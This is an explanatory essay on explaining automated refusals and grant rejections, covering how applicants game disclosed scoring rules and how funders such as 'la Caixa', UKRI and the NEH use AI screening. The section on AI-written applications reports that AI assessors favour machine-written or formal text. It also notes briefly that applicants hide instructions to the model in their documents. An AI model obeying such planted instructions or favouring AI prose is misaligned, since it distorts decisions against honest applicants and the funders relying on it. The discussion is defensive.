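The burden also falls unevenly, because faking is easier for some applicants. An applicant with an accountant, for example, can rearrange her finances more cheaply than one without. Suppose each faked point costs 2 for applicants with accountants and 5 for those without. The second group can then afford to fake less than two points.

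| Pass mark | First group: accepted above | Second group: accepted above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 48 |
| 53 | 48 | 51 |
| 55 | 50 | 53 |

No single pass mark is right for both groups. At 53, the fund accepts people from the first group with honest scores between 48 and 50, who don't deserve a grant, and rejects people from the second group with honest scores between 50 and 51, who do. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found this pattern whenever one group faces higher costs than another. They also found cases in which subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs helped the institution but left both groups worse off.

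Developers can take the burden into account. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a way to train a model that lets its operator trade some accuracy for better outcomes for applicants. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and a lender has little financial reason to give up any.

### Rewarding real effort

Disclosure is less risky for a funder if the easiest way for applicants to raise their scores is to make the improvements the funder wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can achieve this. No rule can if applicants could do better on everything the funder measures by shifting their effort from those improvements to something else.

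Suppose a training fund wants unemployed applicants to look seriously for work, and scores them on how many job applications they have sent. In an hour, someone can write 2 careful applications or send 20 copies of the same letter. Sending copies earns ten times as many points, however many the fund awards per application.

The fund could also count interviews. If an hour of careful applications leads to 0.5 interviews on average and an hour of copying leads to 0.1, then with one point per application and *w* points per interview, careful work scores 2 + 0.5*w* and copying scores 20 + 0.1*w*. Careful work scores higher when an interview is worth more than 45 points.

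Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any reasonable rule can encourage the effort a funder wants, a simple weighted sum can too. A weighted sum is easy to publish, and it has to be public to work, since an applicant who doesn't know that interviews count has no reason to stop copying letters. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to applicants who only partly understand the rule, or who don't know which actions lead to which results.

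### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began interviewing households for the Census of the Poor (SISBEN). A computer program turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) studied what happened when local officials learned the formula, using data on about 18 million people in urban areas.

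Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Separate household surveys in 1997 and 2003, which didn't determine anyone's benefits, showed no such gap when scored with the same formula. A recession in 1999 wouldn't have made scores bunch at exactly 47, though it could have made more families poor.

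Much of the evidence suggests that officials manipulated the scores. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified some 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97 percent of whom scored below the cutoff. The gap at 47 was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits their theory that politicians were lowering scores to win votes.

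In their 2010 working paper, they estimated that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of around 7 percent of the health and social security budget. They called this a "back of the envelope" calculation, and some of those people may have been poor enough to deserve help anyway.

This is strong evidence that disclosing a formula can do serious damage, but the people who exploited it on the largest scale also controlled the records. A family told why it was refused can't enter 45,000 false interviews. Keeping the public uninformed had also given politicians an opportunity. Before 1998, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and some mayors held many interviews just before elections.

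Colombia began a second census in 2003 with a new, secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite a study that found people manipulated that census too. The national planning department announced another reform to punish cheats in *Aprobada reforma al Sisbén para hacer justicia social* (2016).

### Phone habits in Kenya

A field experiment in Nairobi measured the harm from disclosure more directly. Some Kenyan lenders use data on people's phone use to decide whom to lend to. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that collected similar data from 1,557 people. They couldn't legally make loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them. One weekly challenge offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, then about $10, if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Since making more calls doesn't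 raise anyone's income, any change in behaviour was gaming.

The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit, by paying randomly chosen participants for single actions such as receiving a call. In their model, someone who would normally do something *x* times a week changes to:

x* = x + β/c

Here *β* is the reward for each extra action and *c* measures how hard the habit is to change. The standard rule for guessing income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, and *c* for texts was 0.035. The model therefore predicts that a participant who knows the rule will send about 11 fewer texts a week.

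A standard method chooses the rewards that best fit people's normal behaviour, while the robust method chooses those that will fit best after people have responded to them. For income, the robust method cut the deduction to 0.107 cents per text, so that participants would send only about three fewer texts. It also shifted some weight to evening texts, which are harder to change.

The researchers then compared the two kinds of rule across several predictions, including income and intelligence. Some participants knew only what the app was designed to predict. Others also saw the formula in plain language and could work out their earnings using a calculator with sliders.

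| Rule | Known to participants? | Typical error in payments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | $3.78 |
| Standard | Yes | $4.64 |
| Robust | No | $3.71 |
| Robust | Yes | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased the error by 23 percent, while replacing it with a robust rule and disclosing that increased it by only 9.3 percent. For the income challenge alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance, so the result depends on pooling all the predictions.

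The participants had unusually favourable conditions for gaming. They had the full formula before they acted, faced no penalty, and had discussed ways of changing their phone habits when they joined, according to an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). A refused borrower who learns that "number of late payments" counted against her knows much less and would find that factor much harder to fake. But the experiment lasted only months, and people might find better tricks over several years. Gaming was also about twice as easy for someone near the top of the range of ability as for someone near the bottom, which is the kind of inequality that worries Hu and colleagues.

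### Does secrecy protect the system?

In the Nairobi experiment, secrecy made gaming harder. Participants who knew the formula changed their habits in the profitable direction about 75 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who didn't, although many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. Hardt and colleagues accept that some systems may need secrecy to work well. But they don't consider it a robust defence, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions.

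Björkegren and colleagues describe one such case, which Bloomberg reported in 2015. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study how a phone-based lender approved loans. After several months he had worked out its method, and he took $30,000 in one day.

Applicants can also get clues about scoring from the application form. Björkegren and colleagues note that when a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey. They did so without being told how many points a television was worth.

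If a rule is officially secret, applicants with money or contacts are the most likely to learn it. A consultant who handles 200 applications a year will notice which ones succeed and can sell that knowledge, while a first-time applicant can't see the pattern. Secrecy can therefore fail to stop much of the gaming by well-advised applicants, and it deprives everyone else of the information they need to improve their applications or correct a mistake.

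Secrecy can make the funder's decisions less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied a funder that hides its decision rule but chooses that rule assuming applicants have guessed it almost correctly. They proved that small errors in those guesses can greatly increase the funder's error rate.

The fund with a pass mark of 55 shows how. It chose that mark because it expected deserving applicants to fake their way up from 50. Suppose it keeps the mark secret, and word gets around that it is 54. Everyone with an honest score between 50 and 54 who is willing to cheat will fake just enough to reach 54 and be rejected. Those between 54 and 55 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. The fund now wrongly rejects all 100 applicants between 50 and 55, whereas it rejected only the 30 honest ones when the mark was published.

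A funder could avoid this by leaving the mark at 50, but then it would have to accept the applicants who guess correctly and cheat. Frequently changing the rule doesn't necessarily help either. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In that case, hiding the current rule can lead to more mistakes than revealing it.

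### Applications that AI writes for AI

Language models have made one kind of faking almost free. Suppose a grant is worth 10 and an assessor gives points for clear and confident writing. When a faked point cost 2, only applicants less than five points short would pay for a better text. If a chatbot cuts that cost to 0.1, applicants could justify faking up to 100 points, which is the entire scale. The assessor can then learn almost nothing from good writing about who deserves the money.

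Applicants can use a chatbot without gaming the system. A nurse with a sound plan for a clinic but poor English may use one to describe the plan accurately, which would help an assessor who had marked her down for grammar make a better decision. She would be gaming the system if she let the chatbot add a partnership that doesn't exist or a plan for measuring results that she doesn't intend to carry out.

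AI assessors may prefer text that AI has written. Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between products, research papers and films described by either people or models (*AI–AI Bias*, 2025). The models tended to choose the options that a model had described. Xu, Li and Jiang simulated recruitment for 24 occupations (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025). Candidates whose CVs were written by the same model as the assessor were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs.

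Neither study involved applications for money. The closest evidence comes from Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone. Applicants can get a formal tone from a chatbot in seconds, though a preference for formality isn't quite a preference for machine-written text.

A funder can use its paired tests of past applications to check the effect of style, by having another model reword the applications without changing any facts. If many decisions change, the funder should stop giving points for style. Some applicants also hide instructions to the model in their documents, so funders should screen for these before any model reads the documents.

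Explanations of weak writing are particularly easy to exploit. If a funder tells a charity that its proposal "lacked a clear plan for measuring results", the charity can have a chatbot write one immediately. The feedback is still worth giving if the funder then asks who will collect the results and what that will cost, because a charity with no real plan will struggle to answer.

### Making gaming harder

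Funders can often reduce gaming without hiding their reasons.

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verified data | Income, debts and other facts that a third party records | Excludes people without formal records, and the records may be wrong |
| Features that are costly to fake | Scores based on behaviour | These may be just as hard to improve honestly |
| Audits | Claims that an investigator can check later | Investigations can burden or wrongly accuse honest people |
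| Reasons only for the refused person | Systems that score many factors | Advisers and fraudsters can pool their letters |
| Delayed disclosure | Funding rounds with new criteria each time | Comes too late to help anyone in the current round |

Verifying what applicants submit is the most direct way to prevent gaming. If the rent fund gets statements straight from the bank, applicants who know the income limit can't get under it by forging a statement. But even reliable bank data would show £600 arriving in the tenant's account without showing that it was a gift. She needs to know why she was refused before she can correct the mistake.

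Relying on features that are hard to fake can be unfair to newcomers. For example, a recent immigrant can't acquire a 20-year credit history just by being responsible. But dropping every feature that people can manipulate wastes information. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that removing the most easily manipulated habits sometimes made predictions worse, whereas their method could give those habits less weight and still learn from them.

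Audits deter faking by reducing what an applicant can expect to gain from it. Suppose the fund with a pass mark of 50 investigates one in five successful applicants, catches every cheat among them, takes back the grant and imposes a penalty of 30. An applicant who fakes has an 80 percent chance of keeping a grant worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of losing 30, so she can expect to gain 2 before paying for the faked points. Only people less than one point short would still find it worthwhile. The fund can therefore keep its pass mark at 50 rather than make honest applicants clear a higher one.

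Giving reasons only to the refused person limits how much each applicant learns, but the protection is weak if she can apply repeatedly. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards succeeded without any letters. A lender can check identities and limit repeat applications to stop people from testing false information. Free advisers, whom Vredenburgh wants applicants to have, will still compare letters, which helps honest applicants.

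A funder can also remove the incentive to fake by replacing the fixed pass mark with a gradually rising chance of success, a kind of rule that *The Role of Randomness and Noise* examines. Suppose the chance rises by 20 percentage points with each point scored, from zero at 47.5 to 100% at 52.5. A faked point then adds 2 to an applicant's expected gain and costs her 2, so she has no reason to fake it even if she knows the exact rule. The fund will make some mistakes, accepting a few people just below 50 and refusing a few just above. A grant-maker might accept that, but a benefits agency can't use chance to decide whether someone receives a legal entitlement.

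### Explanations that give little away

Explanations are least risky when they describe facts in the applicant's own file that the funder can verify. If the city tells a tenant, "We counted £600 from your sister as income," the tenant can correct a mistake. Other applicants could use that explanation to cheat only by passing off wages as gifts, and the city can guard against this by asking for evidence of who sent the money. Citing eligibility rules set by law reveals nothing new because those rules are already public.

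Giving applicants reasons that point towards a real improvement is also fairly safe. US lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and they still rely on credit scores. One likely explanation is that the common reasons, such as late payments and high debts, come from records that other companies keep, so an applicant's easiest response is usually to pay her bills.

Revealing exact weights is more dangerous when they apply to things people can easily change, such as the number of texts they send or the phrases in a proposal. A funder can usually explain a rejection without revealing them. For instance, it could tell an applicant that her budget didn't cover staff costs without saying how many points she lost for that. If the funder believes that naming a factor at all would make the factor useless, it should ask whether something so easy to fake ought to decide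 who gets money.

The strongest argument for secrecy is in fraud checks, because someone who knows what triggers an investigation can avoid triggering one. But an agency can keep the trigger secret and still explain a refusal. For example, software might flag a claim because three applicants share a bank account, and an investigator might then find that the claimant has an undeclared job. The job is the reason for the refusal, so the agency can tell her about it without mentioning the bank account. If the investigator finds nothing, the flag alone doesn't justify a refusal.

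## What can a funder explain when grants are competitive?

A rent fund with an income limit can tell a rejected tenant that her income was too high. A research funder often has no such limit to cite, because its applicants compete with one another. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, funders sometimes receive more than 100 proposals for every award they make. Many of the rejected proposals have no flaws that the winning proposals don't share.

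### When the true reason is rank

Suppose a foundation can afford ten grants and receives 100 proposals, which reviewers score from 1 to 8. A marine biologist's proposal meets all the published criteria, scores 6.4 and ranks 14th. The tenth-ranked proposal scores 6.5. One reviewer remarked that her sample was small, so the foundation tells her that it rejected the proposal for that reason.

The remark may be fair. Her small sample helps to explain her score, and a larger one might have raised it. But the foundation rejected her because 13 proposals scored higher and it had money for ten. Some of the ten winners may have had small samples too, and she would have won with the same proposal if four of the teams above her had not applied.

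Advice about what to change is also less reliable for a grant than for a loan. The foundation could truthfully tell her that another 0.2 points would have won her a grant this year, but next year's cutoff will depend on who applies, so the foundation can't tell her what score she will need.

To explain fully why the tenth proposal beat hers, the foundation would have to show her that proposal, which another team submitted in confidence. It can still share her rank, her score on each criterion beside the winners' average, and the reviewers' comments, presented as comments rather than as the cause of the rejection. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, does something similar in its HealthCare Research programme. Under its guidelines, applicants receive a report that compares their proposal's performance with others in the same category and includes the experts' comments.

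### How far reviewers agree

A proposal's rank is a good reason for rejecting it only if the rank depends more on the proposal than on who reviewed it. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. The reviewers also didn't agree in their written critiques about strengths and weaknesses, or about what score a given number of weaknesses deserved.

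But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. In *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed that leaving out weaker proposals can reduce measured agreement to zero, even when reviewers can tell good proposals from bad.

A newer and much larger study, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026), used 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The average correlation between two reviewers was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.38 between two members of the final panels, perhaps partly because panel members usually see the reviewers' reports before they score.

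Funders reduce the effect of individual reviewers by averaging several scores. If two reviewers' scores correlate at *r*, a standard formula estimates the correlation between the average of *k* reviewers and the average of another *k*:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three reviewers and *r* at 0.24, R is 0.72/1.48, or about 0.49. The marine biologist's foundation would need 13 reviewers for each proposal to raise R to 0.8. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and three new reviewers read each of the same 100 proposals. With R at 0.49, only about three of the original ten winners would win again, compared with one on average if the winners were drawn at random.

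The "la Caixa" Foundation has published a comparable figure for its main biomedical programme, in which outside reviewers score proposals and a panel then interviews the best applicants in each field. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2020 round, a proposal's rank among 12 changed by an average of 3.79 places between the two stages. Random shuffling would have changed it by 3.97. The shortlist held only the top proposals, which are the hardest to separate, and the interviews gave the panels new information. Even so, a shortlisted applicant's rank after the first stage barely predicted her rank after the second.

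This limits what a reviewer's comment can explain. "The sample is too small" may be the real reason one reviewer gave a 5. But if the marine biologist enlarges the sample and reapplies, three other people may read the proposal and object to the budget. A funder could help by saying how many reviewers made each criticism independently, since a criticism all three made is more likely to come up again.

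A reason can also be accurate, shared by every reviewer and still bad for research as a whole. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two proposals to study AI-driven news. One covers a language with few speakers and no existing data, and the other covers a widely used English-language system for which data and early results already exist. A panel could reasonably call the second more feasible. If panels keep doing so, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it lacks earlier research.

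### More proposals for the same money

Competition for grants has become much tougher since chatbots made proposals easier to write. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) found that 12 funders received on average 57 percent more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Applications for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142 percent.

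If a funder that used to support one proposal in five receives 57 percent more proposals, it can support only about one in eight with the same budget, so it rejects more good ones. Reviewers also learn less from polished writing than they used to. Geraint Rees, who analysed the data with RoRI's director James Wilsdon, says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* that it improves the weakest proposals but not the best.

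*The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) points to tighter finances as a cause alongside AI, since they leave researchers with fewer opportunities and more pressure to win each one. Britain's main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has halved the number of grants it makes in seven years while applications have risen by more than 80 percent, so the share that succeed has fallen by over 70 percent, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. A funder in that position has less time to explain each rejection because there are more of them.

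### How "la Caixa" screens proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation is one of the few funders to have described in detail how it uses AI to reject proposals. Its biomedical programme offers up to €1 million per project in Spain and Portugal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who include foundation staff and its contractors, explain the method:

1. Developers trained three language models on the full texts of proposals from earlier rounds and the scores that peer reviewers had given them. The models are small ones that sort text into categories, not chatbots, and they receive no personal or institutional data.
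2. The developers divided the scores, which run from 1 to 8, into three classes. For the 2023 round, the bottom class was below 5.54 and the top class above 6.19.
3. Each model predicts the class of every new proposal. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.
4. Two experts who have served on earlier selection committees look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes to peer review like the others.

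| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued by the experts | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | None (86 in a live round) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | Not published | Not published | 78 |

The 2025 figures for flagged and rescued proposals come from a Nature report excerpted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. They match the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* for that year, which lists 76 proposals removed, 638 sent to peer review and 34 funded. The foundation's *Results of the Call* for 2026 reports that one applicant withdrew after the system flagged the proposal, and that 32 projects won funding.

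At least three reviewers read each proposal that passes, so removing 76 proposals saved at least 228 full reviews in 2025. The screening required 244 quick checks, two for each flagged proposal. The saving is modest, and some experts who took part in the trial doubted that it was worth the trouble.

During the trial, the foundation secretly ran the models alongside its normal process, so it could see how the proposals they flagged fared without being removed. None of the 30 flagged proposals that the experts rescued reached an interview. But the foundation funded one flagged proposal that both experts would have removed. The experts also wanted to discard one of 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in, and it was funded too. Both funded proposals differed greatly from those that usually succeed in the programme.

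After 2022 the foundation could no longer count such mistakes, because the proposals it removes never get a peer review score. It could estimate how many it makes by sending a random sample of the flagged proposals to peer review without telling the reviewers which ones they were.

### Resemblance to past proposals

The excerpt from Nature says that the foundation trained its system on successful applications, but the foundation says the models learned from the scores of past proposals, including bad ones. A flag from a model trained only on successful applications could show how far a new proposal is from them, whereas a flag from these models is an estimate that reviewers would have scored the proposal poorly.

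But both kinds of model measure resemblance. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues told the experts that the system has no evaluation criteria and relies on statistical similarities with earlier proposals. They accept that it may flag a good proposal for being too unusual. Yet the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025 encourage "unconventional approaches to health problems". Applicants who proposed such approaches were more likely to need the experts to overrule the system.

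The system may also reinforce its own mistakes. The foundation retrains the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the bottom class to include proposals that the screening removed, which no peer reviewer scored. If one year the models wrongly reject a proposal that uses an unfamiliar method, that proposal can become an example of a bad one the next.

The foundation found no systematic bias in its earlier human reviews. In its published results for the 2025 and 2026 rounds, however, 11.5 percent of proposals led by women dropped out at this stage, compared with 9.0 percent of those led by men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a tenth of the time, so the figures don't establish bias. They also combine the models' flags with the experts' decisions. Publishing the flags separately would show whether any difference came from the software.

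### What the rejected applicants learned

To help the experts, the developers built an explanation tool that works like the erasure test. It scores the whole proposal, then each section alone, then the proposal with one section missing. In one example, the score rose when the tool left out the section on ethical and social issues, so that section had counted against the proposal.

That is more than most funders could say about a human reviewer's judgment, but the applicant still doesn't learn what was wrong with the section. The section might have been careless, or it might have discussed a problem that no earlier proposal had raised. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call explainability the system's major limitation and say it needs more work before it can give applicants meaningful feedback. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025)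 reports that in July 2025 the foundation was planning a project to improve the explanations and public access to the algorithm.

The 2025 rules openly describe the screening, including the AI's part in it. Under these rules, applicants who fail the screening are notified by email and cannot appeal. Applicants who pass receive an evaluation report after each later stage.

The penalty for failing the screening has since increased. In 2025, researchers whose proposals the "la Caixa" Foundation removed could lead another the following year. The foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars anyone who led a proposal that failed the screening in 2026, along with the principal investigators at partner institutions. It also bars researchers whose proposals got low scores from peer reviewers, but they at least got a full review. A person who loses a year's eligibility has a stronger claim to a specific reason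 than one who can try again.

The foundation could explain a rejection accurately without solving the explainability problem. It might write: "Our software compared your proposal with earlier ones and predicted that reviewers would score it below 5.54. Two experts read it and agreed that it was not ready for review." It could then add each expert's own reason in a sentence or two. The applicant would learn how the proposal was screened and, from the experts' reasons, something about the research itself.

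### Other funders' experiments

A British funder went further than "la Caixa". AI eliminated half of the applications to a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that, after a backlash, CRANE, the body responsible for the call, had said it would look again at all the applications. When nobody has read a rejected proposal, the funder can offer only the software's explanation.

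UKRI itself is moving more cautiously. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and in October 2026 it began adopting eight measures. Several of them affect what it can tell people who lose:

- **Desk rejection.** UKRI staff will test an initial triage in which they can reject applications before any expert review. A member of staff can say why she rejected something, and a reason such as "this is outside the scope of the call" is easy to check.
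- **Distributed peer review.** Applicants assess one another's proposals. This produces plenty of comments, but they come from competitors.
- **Weighted criteria.** UKRI will try giving separate weights to excellence and to a programme's strategic aims. A researcher could then learn that she lost on strategic fit, which would save her from rewriting a sound experiment.
- **A retrospective AI trial.** UKRI will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made.

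The retrospective trial is a sensible place to start because it can't harm any applicant. Its results will need careful reading, since the human decisions are an unreliable standard. In Yusuf's study, the best of six freely downloadable models, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between the reviewers themselves. Its correlation with panel members was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between the panel members. Yusuf suggests using such models to help identify the weakest proposals or to replace one reviewer. More capable models may match the panels better, but a model could predict the panels' decisions without having good reasons for its own. UKRI should therefore also test whether changing the facts that a model cites would change its conclusion.

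The European Research Council (ERC) forbids reviewers to use AI to judge a proposal's merit or to summarise it as a substitute for reading it in full, even on their own computers (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). They may use AI to polish the language of their reports. ERC applicants should therefore receive reasons that a person thought of, although these may be no more consistent than other reviewers' reasons.

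ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious health research, allows what the ERC prohibits. The agency says in *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* that it will pilot language models in the first review of submissions to one programme. The models will organise and summarise short outlines of applicants' ideas and pick out key information, and human experts will make every decision. As in benefits cases, an expert could reject an applicant because a summary left something out. If the agency kept the summaries and sent each applicant her own, she could spot the omission.

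### Reviewers who see the AI's reasons

MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises, tested how AI advice changes people's screening decisions (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 2024). In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 less experienced screeners assessed 48 entries in a health equity competition. Some screeners worked alone, some saw pass or fail recommendations from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons.

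Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application than those without it. Adding reasons to the advice made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow it on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective criteria, such as whether an application was complete.

Written reasons therefore influenced the screeners most on the questions where they had the least to check those reasons against. If a funder shows its reviewers a model's rationale, they may adopt it and sincerely repeat the model's view in the letter to the applicant. The funder could avoid this by asking reviewers to write their own reasons before they see the model's.

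In *The Future of Grant-Making*, Wagh and Hanna draw a more optimistic lesson from the same collaboration. They report that AI was most reliable on basic eligibility and helped less experienced reviewers decide more consistently, though it didn't make individual reviews much faster. They recommend using AI to assess objective criteria and people to judge potential impact and innovation. That division would suit explanations too, because an applicant can check an objective reason for rejection, such as her project being outside the eligible region.

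### Humanities grants and the 120-character rationale

The US government used ChatGPT's reasons far less carefully when it cancelled grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 2025. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump had set up to cut spending, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They asked for a verdict and a rationale in under 120 characters, or about 20 words.

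The terminations did not depend on rank, because the NEH had already awarded these grants after expert review. ChatGPT was given a brief description of each project instead of the full proposal, and it was not asked about merit.

In May 2026 a federal court in New York held that the government had unlawfully terminated more than 1,400 grants. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for viewpoints it associated with DEI, and had also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The court also held that the department's staff had no legal authority to terminate the grants. None of these grounds depended on whether ChatGPT's rationales were accurate. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not have made the terminations lawful, because the government wasn't allowed to cancel grants based on those viewpoints.

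The written record did help the grantees, because it showed what the staff had been looking for. Someone who loses a competition would find it much harder to prove what the funder was looking for. If a funder quietly marked down proposals on a disfavoured subject, each applicant would see only a slightly lower score and a rank below the funding cutoff. At least when the money is public, the funder should keep both the model's outputs and the instructions it was given, so that a court or auditor can find out what the model was told to look for.

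### Drawing lots among good proposals

If reviewers can't reliably tell whether the 10th proposal is better than the 14th, a funder can acknowledge this by using a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the proposals that aren't good enough and sometimes select the very best for funding, then a random draw decides among the rest.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only for close calls. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2022) set out a method for identifying them in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank, adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers, and gives an uncertainty range. The foundation funds proposals whose range is entirely above the funding line and rejects those whose range is entirely below it. Proposals whose range crosses the line can enter the draw.

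Suppose six proposals are clear winners and the next 16 are too close to separate, including the marine biologist's, whose estimated rank is between 8th and 20th. The foundation draws lots among the 16 for its four remaining grants, and she doesn't get one. It can tell her, "Your proposal was good enough to fund. We could not reliably distinguish it from 15 others, so we drew lots for four grants. You had a one in four chance." This explanation is true, and the foundation doesn't have to use a weakness in her proposal as an excuse. She also learns that she can reasonably resubmit the proposal unchanged.

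Applicants seem willing to accept lotteries in some circumstances. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants and found that 63 percent of the 126 who replied supported random selection for these grants and 25 percent opposed it. For other types of grant, only 40 percent supported it and 37 percent opposed it. Past winners were more supportive than losers. Most respondents said that the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

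A lottery discards any information the ranking contained. The "la Caixa" Foundation considered using one after its initial screening but decided against it, partly because about 30 percent of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, and random selection would have funded some of them. The Swiss method largely avoids this problem by using a lottery only when reviewers' scores are too close to separate proposals.

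When proposals are easy to produce, researchers can also improve their odds in a lottery by submitting more of them. If each entry has a one in three chance of being drawn, a researcher who uses AI to produce five acceptable proposals has an 87 percent chance of winning at least once. A funder that draws lots therefore has to limit how many proposals each person can submit.

A funder also can't use the draw to explain a rejection to applicants whose proposals never reached it. If software decides which proposals are good enough to enter, the applicants it excludes are in the same position as those whom "la Caixa" removes. They need to know which standard their proposal failed to meet and who, if anyone, read it.

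## Do appeals correct wrongful rejections?

A researcher whose proposal fails the "la Caixa" screening can't appeal. Someone refused a loan can complain or correct wrong data, but can rarely ask an independent body to order the lender to approve it. People refused a public benefit have much stronger rights, and those who reach a hearing often win. Most never reach one, so appeals leave many wrongful refusals uncorrected.

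### Six ways to correct a refusal

| Mechanism | What happens | What it can fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | Another official at the same agency looks again | Missing documents and simple slips | The official may rely on the same faulty assessment |
| Independent tribunal | A judge or panel decides the case afresh | Wrong facts and poor judgement in one case | Helps only people who appeal |
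| Court review of legality | A judge checks whether the agency followed the law | Unlawful rules and unfair procedure | The court usually sends the case back to the agency |
| Ombudsman | An independent official investigates complaints | Bad notices, delays and faults that affect many people | Often has power only to recommend a remedy |
| Group litigation | A few people sue on behalf of many | Faults that affect the whole group | Takes years and needs lawyers |
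| Automatic re-examination | The agency reopens similar cases after finding a mistake | A known fault, even for people who never complained | Finds only the fault the agency looks for |

Reconsideration is the quickest of these, but it can repeat the original mistake. In Britain, adults who disagree with a decision on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit, must ask the DWP to reconsider before they can go to a tribunal. According to the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review*, the officials who reconsider rely on the original assessment and can lower an existing award. If the caseworker who reconsiders the rent claim sees only the software's total of £2,300, he will refuse the tenant again.

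A tribunal that decides a case afresh can award the money without knowing why the software refused the claimant. It can read her bank statement and see, for example, that £600 came from her sister. She needs the explanation earlier, when she is deciding whether to appeal and what evidence to bring.

An ombudsman can investigate a whole system after a few complaints. In one such investigation in Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support under a partly automated compliance system (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*).

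### How 184 mistakes survive

Suppose the rent fund refuses 1,000 households in a year, 200 of them wrongly. If 10 percent of those 200 appeal and 80 percent of the appellants win, the city corrects 16 mistakes. Of the 184 households still wrongly refused, 4 appealed and lost, and 180 never appealed.

The share of mistakes that appeals correct is:

share corrected = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

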